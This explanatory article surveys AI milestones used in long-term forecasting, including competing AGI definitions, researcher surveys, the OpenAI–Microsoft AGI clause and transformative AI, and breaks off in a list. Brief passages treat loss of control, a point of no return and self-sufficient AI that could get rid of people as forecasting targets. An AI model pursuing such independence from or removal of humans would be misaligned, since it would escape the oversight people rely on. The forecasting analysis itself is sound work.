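# Which AI capability milestones matter most for long-term forecasting

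## What forecasters mean by a milestone

An AI milestone is a defined level of AI capability, use or effect whose date people can try to forecast. Some milestones are narrow, such as an AI that writes a working payment site from scratch. Others would change the course of history, such as AI systems doing all AI research. A forecaster's timeline for a milestone is a probability distribution over the date the world reaches it, although in conversation people often use "timeline" to mean a single year.

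Governments, companies and researchers use AI timelines to decide what to do now and what can wait. A ministry that expects powerful AI in three years has little use for a research programme that will take ten to produce results. But "powerful AI" could mean many things, and forecasters who agree about the technology can still give very different dates because they have different events in mind.

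### How to read a timeline

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 90% by the end of 2060 (the numbers are invented). The 50% date is the median, meaning the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by then as not. The other two dates, the 10th and 90th percentiles, bound an 80% interval. That leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2060 or never.

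Let T be the date of the event and F(t) the probability that T ≤ t. The median is the date m for which F(m) = 0.5. F may level off below 1, since some milestones may never arrive. This is a good reason to quote medians, because the average date has no finite value if there is any chance the milestone never arrives.

The invented timeline is lopsided, with five years between the 10th percentile and the median and twenty-seven between the median and the 90th. Real timelines tend to have the same shape, because a future event can't happen before today but can be late by any amount. The most likely year, the mode, therefore usually falls earlier than the median, and people confuse the two. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, complained that several newspapers had compared its old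 modal year with a date from its new model, run at median settings, and reported the difference as a delay. Part of the delay was real. The newspapers' comparison could not have measured it, but one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months.

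The width of a forecast interval reflects how uncertain the forecaster is, and forecasters can misjudge that too. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits a January 2026 forecast of how long the software tasks that AI completes about half the time would be by the end of that year. Task length is measured by the hours a human expert needs. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had put the median at 24 hours, the 20th percentile at 15 and the 80th at 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours. Two in five results should fall outside a 60% interval, but the new guess was more than double the old 80th percentile, with ten months of the year left.

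A timeline with clear dates can also mislead readers who don't know how it defines its milestone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, as of February 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, thinks the definition is poor. The dates are for meeting those four conditions, not for machines running the economy.

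### Capability, use and effect

A capability milestone concerns what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A use milestone concerns how much people and firms use it. An effect milestone concerns what changes as a result, for instance in employment, economic growth or the balance of power.

Three forecasters could give 2027, 2032 and 2037 as the year in which "AI takes over bookkeeping", and all three could be right. Suppose that in 2027 the developer of an AI bookkeeper called Tally shows that it can close a small firm's monthly accounts with no human help, more cheaply and with fewer errors than a person. Tally keeps the books at half of all small firms only in 2032, because software vendors first have to connect it to the banks, tax authorities have to accept its filings, and insurers have to settle who pays for its mistakes. The number of human bookkeepers does not halve until 2037,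 since many firms wait for staff to retire or find them other work.

The stages don't have to come in that order either. An owner might install Tally in 2026, before it works. Students might stop training as bookkeepers as soon as they hear of it, so it would have an effect before anyone used it. And if cheap bookkeeping leads firms to want much more of it, employment may never fall.

Software engineering is a real case that is further along than most. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, uses it to illustrate a framework with four stages: models gain capabilities, companies build products on them (here, coding agents), early adopters learn how to work with the products, and organisations then restructure around them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies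 still need engineers, although a year earlier people had either hoped or feared that reaching this point would make engineers obsolete. The companies ship software moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether the software's users are better off.

Capability scores can likewise rise faster than real-world effects. OpenAI spent heavily to build GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs, and it looked like the best available early sign of automation. Models soon matched industry experts on it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that the economic impact nevertheless stayed muted, and attributes this to the benchmark leaving out much of what the jobs involve. The effects could also just be slow to start, and a few months of muted impact is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

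People may really disagree about how long the lag will be between AGI and AI transforming the physical world. Two people who both predict AGI by 2030 can have quite different expectations for the 2040s. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not very worried about catastrophe from AI expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

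### What makes a milestone worth forecasting

A good milestone tracks something people care about. It can be forecast, for example by extending a trend or running a model. It is concrete enough that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it has happened. Ideally, it depends only on the AI, not on laws, prices and habits. A definition that does better on one of these criteria often does worse on another.

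Of the qualities a milestone should have, concreteness and relevance conflict most often. The point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI, is about as relevant as a milestone can be to what worries many forecasters. But people might lose that ability over years, with no single moment when it ends, and forecasting the loss requires forecasting several narrower events first. A feat that anyone can verify is concrete but can lack relevance. For example, a program called Racter met the seemingly demanding milestone "an AI writes a published book" in 1984, with a volume of near-nonsense that interested people because a computer had written it.

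Making a definition more precise can make it worse. For example, "AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely" is precise enough to bet on, but the forecast then depends on the last few jobs to be automated. People may reserve some of these for humans because somebody has to bear legal responsibility, and hardly anyone who asks about timelines has those last jobs in mind.

A measure that is easy to extrapolate may be hard to connect to the event being forecast. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, has risen steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate the trend. The AI Futures Project used it to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they do not know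 what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers who use it, which is more closely tied to the event but harder to measure.

The last test, that a milestone should depend on the AI alone, is the one forecasters most readily give up. Cotra deliberately drops it in an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The essay uses the milestone of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. Reaching it requires both capable AI and the deployment of that AI in power stations and chip factories. Cotra sees this as an advantage. The essay argues that companies will race to automate their own supply chains once AI can run them, and that the milestone reveals a real disagreement about the future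 with anyone who doubts this. However, a single date for the milestone combines a guess about technology with a guess about adoption, so two forecasters can agree on 2035 while disagreeing about both.

Outsiders also may not know when a milestone has been reached. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that a verdict based on public evidence could come late if companies do not quickly release their most powerful systems. This problem is worse for milestones inside AI companies than for a jump in economic growth, which everyone could eventually see in the statistics, though some years too late to prepare for it.

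### The conditions attached to a forecast

Even after defining a milestone exactly, a forecaster has to say whether it arrives when AI could do something or when AI actually does it, and what the rest of the world is doing in the meantime.

Forecast dates can depend heavily on how a milestone is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. One group gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined medians were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, although the two milestones look nearly the same and both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not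 adoption".

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of about seventy years. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the question about occupations lacked. The occupations question also followed a series of questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through these examples may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. The form of the question mattered even when the definition stayed the same. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. Survey medians on milestones like these are rough measures of opinion and are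 not reliable to within a decade.

The other condition that matters is whether anyone deliberately slows AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes its headline forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a condition can change the forecast date considerably. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody slows AI development and 10% if somebody does, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The median falls before 2030 with the condition and after 2030 without it, though the forecaster's view of the technology is the same in both cases. Lifland and colleagues argue in the same post for pausing or pacing AI development, so they would welcome a slowdown that broke their condition.

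It also matters whether a date comes straight from a model or includes the forecaster's corrections. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's own median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's output. For top-expert-dominating AI, which at least equals the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his median was a year and a half earlier than the model's output.

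### Why definitions matter more as the date approaches

A loose definition of AGI did little harm when AGI seemed half a century away. If two definitions would be met three years apart, a forecaster who expects the easier one to be met in 30 years expects the harder one in 33, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. But if the forecaster expects the easier one in two years, the harder one is five years away, two and a half times as far. Cotra (2026) makes this point in *Six milestones for AI automation*, writing that when timelines are only a few years long, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast."

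Cotra's forecasts for automated AI research depend on the milestone. In April 2026, Cotra guessed that AI might be able to do AI research at all without humans within a couple of years, and that it would take about another couple of years before losing the AI would hurt that research more than losing the humans. Probabilities for a fixed deadline also vary with the milestone, by a factor of twenty in Cotra's predictions for 2026. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave 10% to the near-full automation of AI research, 5% to top-expert-dominating AI, 2.5% to self-sufficient AI and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control.

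### The main candidates

| Milestone | In one line | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks; definitions vary | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans | Capability |
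| Transformative AI | AI brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect |
| Growth threshold | Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grows far faster than before | Effect |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI makes all human researchers at an AI company obsolete | Capability |
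| Automated AI research | AI systems do the work of developing better AI, with little lost if the humans leave | Capability or use, depending on the wording |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and machines could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died | Capability and use |
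| Point of no return | People can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI | Effect |

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians verified the proof's 17 million lines of code by computer (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The researchers in the 2023 survey had given AI even odds of solving problems of that class within 27 years. AI was much weaker at work that no program can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

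## Artificial general intelligence and human-level AI

AGI is the best-known AI milestone and has the most definitions, sometimes several from one company. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, collected a few in a 2026 essay. Google DeepMind has described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described it as a system with "all" the cognitive capabilities humans have. Forecasts based on these two definitions could differ by a decade.

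### How the term arose

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's history from there. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. His definition covers both how the machine resembles a brain and what it can do, while most later definitions cover only what it can do.

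Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve "problems that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". The word "general" distinguished these systems from the narrow programs of the day, each of which did a single task, such as reading postcodes or flagging credit card fraud.

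Other researchers measured AI against human jobs. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun traces the idea from the 1940s onwards and finds that definitions have drifted towards what people can measure and companies can achieve. Most no longer require self-understanding or the ability to learn anything new. François Chollet, however, still defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he tests for it with visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers.

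### Definitions by cognitive tasks

Legg later described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This description does not specify which tasks or which people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The abilities include mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and each counts for 10% of an "AGI score". An AI reaches AGI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

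Extending a straight line from 27% in 2023 through 57% in 2025 gives 100% around 2028, but this projection is unreliable. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so further points had to come from other abilities. One of these, long-term memory storage (the ability to keep learning new information), stood at zero for both the 2023 and 2025 models. An AI could reach 90% on this scale and still lack that ability.

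Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten faculties but do not add up the scores. They propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, then plotting where the AI falls among the humans on each faculty. They set no single cut-off for AGI, though they do describe a system that beats the human median on all ten. Most humans would fail this test for "human-level" intelligence. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (and scores followed a normal distribution), about one in eleven would.

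Several of the faculties also lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues list attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition as areas with large gaps.

Neither framework is meant to predict what happens to jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and their definition leaves out specialised professional know-how.

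### Definitions by economically valuable work

The charter's definition is closer to what most people want to know, and economic value can be measured in money. But the definition leaves several questions open. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. The charter also does not exclude physical work, which makes up much of the valuable work people do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, suspect that OpenAI did not intend to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some kinds of intelligence have no clear price, and that an AI has to be in use before it can produce economic value.

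Another difficulty is that the set of valuable tasks changes. If AI does bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work, and people move to tasks that AI cannot yet do. An AI could improve steadily and never be able to do more than 50% of valuable work, because the tasks it takes over then make up less of the total.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts and forecasters, defines AGI against a fixed human baseline. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Few other definitions set a cost limit.

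METR's *AGI*, a short overview of the concept, defines it more simply as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as experts do, even complicated projects that take months. An AI that could not remember or learn would struggle with a project of that length, so the definition implicitly tests for both abilities. The overview also mentions definitions based on economic growth, which belong with transformative AI.

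### Definitions by level

Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, doubt that AGI should be treated as a single point. They rate systems on performance and generality. "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while superintelligence outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent English writers. AGI must be able to learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help, but it doesn't need physical abilities.

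"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging as of September 2023. It argues that Competent AGI matches most older conceptions of AGI, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. If that is right, "AGI" can mean performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults or at the 99th.

Morris and colleagues do not say what share of tasks an AI must master to earn a level on their scale, only that it will be very high and probably below 100%. This is a large omission because the rating of a system with uneven skills depends almost entirely on that share.

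| Definition | What the AI has to match | Physical work | Learning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most economically valuable work | Unclear | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | The median skilled adult, at most cognitive tasks | Optional | Required | Not mentioned |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, in ten abilities | Left out | One of the ten | Not mentioned |
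| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults, in ten faculties | Motor movements only | One of the ten | Not mentioned |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional, at 90% of non-physical tasks | Left out | Not mentioned | At most five times human labour |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers, at every task | Included | Not mentioned | Below human labour |

### Trying the definitions on real systems

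By late 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported, but METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. This uneven record makes it hard to say how much closer to AGI such a system is.

A proof of one of the most famous problems in mathematics does little to meet any of these definitions. It adds nothing to the score of Hendrycks and colleagues, because their mathematics section stops at calculus and GPT-5 already had full marks on it in 2025. On the levels scale, the proof puts the system at or near the top for a narrow skill, but the general rating depends on most other cognitive tasks. The charter's definition covers paid work, of which research mathematics is a tiny part. High-level machine intelligence requires every task, so the failed evaluations alone rule it out.

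The definitions differ more sharply on whether a system must learn on the job. Suppose a model works out how to use a software library that appeared after its training. Unless its developer retrains it, the model itself does not change, and the next user has to give it the same help again. Such a system would fail Goertzel's definition but could still meet the charter's if most valuable work turns out not to need that kind of learning.

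Tools also complicate testing, because a language model that plays chess badly can download a chess engine and beat any human. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying ability, so they design their tests to catch systems that compensate for lacking it.

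Definitions of AGI also differ on whether price matters. An AI that did a lawyer's work perfectly at twenty times a lawyer's fee could count towards AGI under most definitions in the table, but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's or the survey's. Prices tend to fall, so such an AI may soon meet those definitions too, but a forecaster who ignores price will expect this too early.

### The dispute over whether AGI had arrived

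Claims that AGI already exists go back at least to 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were general enough to qualify. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, called it a "jagged AGI", meaning it was superhuman at some things and poor at others.

The argument resumed around the new year of 2026, when the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the charter's definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, pointing out that Opus 4.5 could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine. Cotra thought better prompts or software around the model would not fix this. AI agents still lagged behind humans at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory,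 which explained why they did badly on long, open-ended projects even though they beat experts at one-off tasks.

Cotra did not think the AGI label was worth arguing over much. She expected that many people who said AGI had arrived would find it crazy to suggest that AI could survive without humans within ten years. If so, the two camps disagree a great deal about the future, and arguing over whether Opus 4.5 is AGI does little to reveal that disagreement.

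Toner counts another claim, made in February 2026, that AGI had arrived. Other serious people at the time thought it was a decade or more away. They were judging the same systems and reached different conclusions, which is evidence against the usual fallback that people will know AGI when they see it.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened.

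OpenAI's charter definition of AGI is too vague for a contract as large as the one with Microsoft, and the companies tried several times to make it more precise. Willison (2026) traces these attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported on in late 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold was measurable, but a company could in principle earn that much from a very popular product that nobody would call AGI.

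Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The declaration would matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever was earlier.

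OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI condition from their deal on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) stated that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would hold a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft for its customers, interpreted the wording about progress as removing the AGI condition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

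The companies tried a charter definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on two calendar dates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI "not a super-useful term" in August 2025, according to *Why there is no AGI* by natlikethat. The episode shows why forecasters should be careful with questions that depend on a company's announcement. While the clause was in force, a forecast of when OpenAI would declare AGI was partly a forecast of a commercial negotiation.

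### What the surveys asked

Survey researchers avoided the term AGI and wrote their own definitions. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to answer.

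Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The published "median" is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

In the question on high-level machine intelligence, respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other question was about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines meet the same standard in every occupation. Both questions excluded cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

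In every published round, survey respondents have predicted that full automation will come much later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet it should come at about the same time or earlier, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could be left.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
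| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | About 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave the 2016 estimate for full automation, which was 122 years away. All three rounds point the same way, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the answers to the two questions. The questions did not attract different kinds of people either, because AI Impacts assigned them at random. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered about tasks and 774 about occupations.

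The remaining explanation is the wording and order of the questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume undisrupted science, but this could account for the 69-year gap only if researchers thought a major disruption was quite likely. The lead-up to the occupations question looks more important. Respondents first gave dates for specific jobs, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just pictured the hardest case, they would probably give a late date for "all occupations". "Occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.

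Averaging the forecasts may widen the gap further. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of respondents think full automation will take many centuries. The average curve then reaches 50% only at the date by which the other 60% give full automation an average probability of 83%. A large sceptical minority can therefore push the published date decades beyond what a typical respondent would say.

The answers were inconsistent in another way. Respondents expected machines to do *every* task by 2047, but they did not expect them to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until 2050. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, about 24 years before that date. These surveys are best used as a record of what researchers thought in 2023. As of October 2025, AI Impacts had not yet published the results of its 2024 round.

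The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel more recently, in April and May 2026. It asked whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under the definition with the cost limit. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected it in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that it happens before 2100, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% later than that. This requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which, based on the experts' other answers, is reached in the late 2050s.

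These dates may be too late. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey about 2025 in which another group of forecasters gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their milestone sounds harder than the panel's, yet their date is about twenty years earlier, so the difference must lie mainly in who was answering. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected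 it later, so the survey's other questions don't show which group's date to believe.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think better definitions would not help. In their 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its use changed world politics at once. They argue that the arrival of AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately consequential.

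On visibility, Kapoor and Narayanan sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Some, like the one in OpenAI's charter, describe AI's impact on the world. Impact is the right thing to focus on, but it depends on the state of the economy, so no laboratory test of an AI could show that such a definition has been met. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions require human-like understanding inside the machine, which is hard to observe and may not matter for its effects. The most common kind relies on behaviour in tests, and developers can train for tests without making anything useful. On this view, the o3 dispute was predictable because people were thinking of different fields, and the distance between a general capability and a useful product varies enormously from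 one field to the next.

The next stage is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after its invention. AI changes the economy only as people adopt it, and adoption requires them to develop products, train staff, reorganise firms and resolve legal questions. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because the growth lasted. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades as well, with people moving into new work along the way. They argue that diffusion also matters most in rivalry between countries, because knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly. A lead of a few months therefore means little, and the advantage goes to the country that puts AI to use.

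Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish an AI's capability, meaning its capacity to solve problems correctly, from its power, meaning what people allow it to do, such as spend money or direct staff. They argue that people can keep withholding power however capable AI becomes, and that businesses have good commercial reasons to supervise it. If they are right, no level of capability marks the point where humans lose control.

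They conclude that an announcement of AGI would not be actionable. Hospitals would still have to test each product, and governments would still have to work on safe adoption.

### Replies from those who expect faster change

The argument depends mostly on the premise that AI will diffuse slowly. Cotra replies that adoption within the AI industry matters more than adoption elsewhere. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to adopt AI, but AI companies are lightly regulated, keen on new technology and already trying to automate their own research as fast as they can. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capability exists. If chip factories or power companies moved too slowly, AI companies could try to take over that work themselves.

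In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange with Narayanan, Cotra observes that they are asking about different events. Narayanan is thinking of the day AI replaces the last job, which the most cautious profession will delay. Cotra wants to know where the first explosive consequences could appear, and people who use AI for harm will not wait for regulators. Cotra fears a scenario in which companies use AI mainly to build better AI, so that the outside world sees little change for a few years and then a great deal at once.

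Narayanan thinks this unlikely because AI has to learn much of what it needs in real organisations, which takes time. An AI booking agent, for example, has to encounter real failures before it can handle them. Cotra replies that training on games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work. On this account, AI lacks a couple of general skills, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. If those skills reached human level, reliability could improve in many fields at once.

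This disagreement is unusually easy to test because Narayanan named what would change his mind. He would reconsider if a developer produced a real-world skill, such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory. He would also reconsider if evidence from inside AI companies showed that staff were deferring to AI across broad areas, with AI systems leading teams and moving large sums of money.

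Software offers some evidence for both Cotra's and Narayanan's views. Companies handed their coding to AI far sooner than the history of electricity would suggest, which fits Cotra's view that technologists adopt AI quickly. But the gains in what those companies ship have been modest, as Narayanan would expect. For the dangers that worry Cotra, adoption inside AI companies matters most, and the comparison with electricity looks weak there.

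The claim that there is nothing to act on also supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's title suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might one day undergo runaway self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it. They object that definitions of AGI do not capture this, since AGI could arrive without runaway self-improvement, or the reverse. This is a good objection to using AGI as a milestone, but their support for early warning systems implies that a more specific milestone could be worth watching for.

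### Naming the change instead

Toner also reaches that conclusion, but as someone who takes very advanced AI seriously and thinks the term has outlived its usefulness. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which is easy to point at from far away but not from inside. In the early 2000s, listeners could tell from the term roughly which direction a speaker had in mind. By 2026, AI had passed some definitions of AGI and was well short of others, so the term was no longer useful even as a rough guide.

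Toner's advice depends on what the speaker means. Someone who only means that AI will get much better can say so, or can talk about superintelligence, which is just as vague but still far enough away to serve as a reference point. Someone who expects a particular development to change the world should name it and explain why. For example, fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as humans could cause huge and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people and could get rid of them. If AI were conscious, that would change how people ought to treat it.

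Unlike "AGI", each item comes with a reason to care about it, but some are no easier to forecast. "As adaptable as humans" still leaves open which humans and at what, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. For people who expect radical change, Toner also suggests events that no one could miss, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. But by the time anyone observed that, it would be much too late to plan for it.

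## Transformative AI and thresholds of economic growth

"Transformative AI" is an effect milestone, defined by the change AI causes rather than by the system itself. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, was using this kind of definition ten years before Toner recommended it. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses the term for AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or ...".

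### Why define AI by its effect

Holden Karnofsky was deciding where the foundation's money would do the most good, so he started from the largest changes in history and considered whether AI could cause another. The answer doesn't depend on whether a machine is conscious or thinks as people do, and it may not depend on generality either. An AI that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would fall well short of AGI, yet it might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar case for the term "transformative AI", arguing that "AGI" and related terms direct concern towards human-like or very general systems, although other kinds could also transform society.

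People easily underestimate the size of the change. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encountered its definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. On its charts of six measures of human well-being and power, the Black Death and the two world wars look minor beside what followed the first industrial revolution.

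Karnofsky's short definition leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a longer one that AI can meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that then drives a transition of this size.
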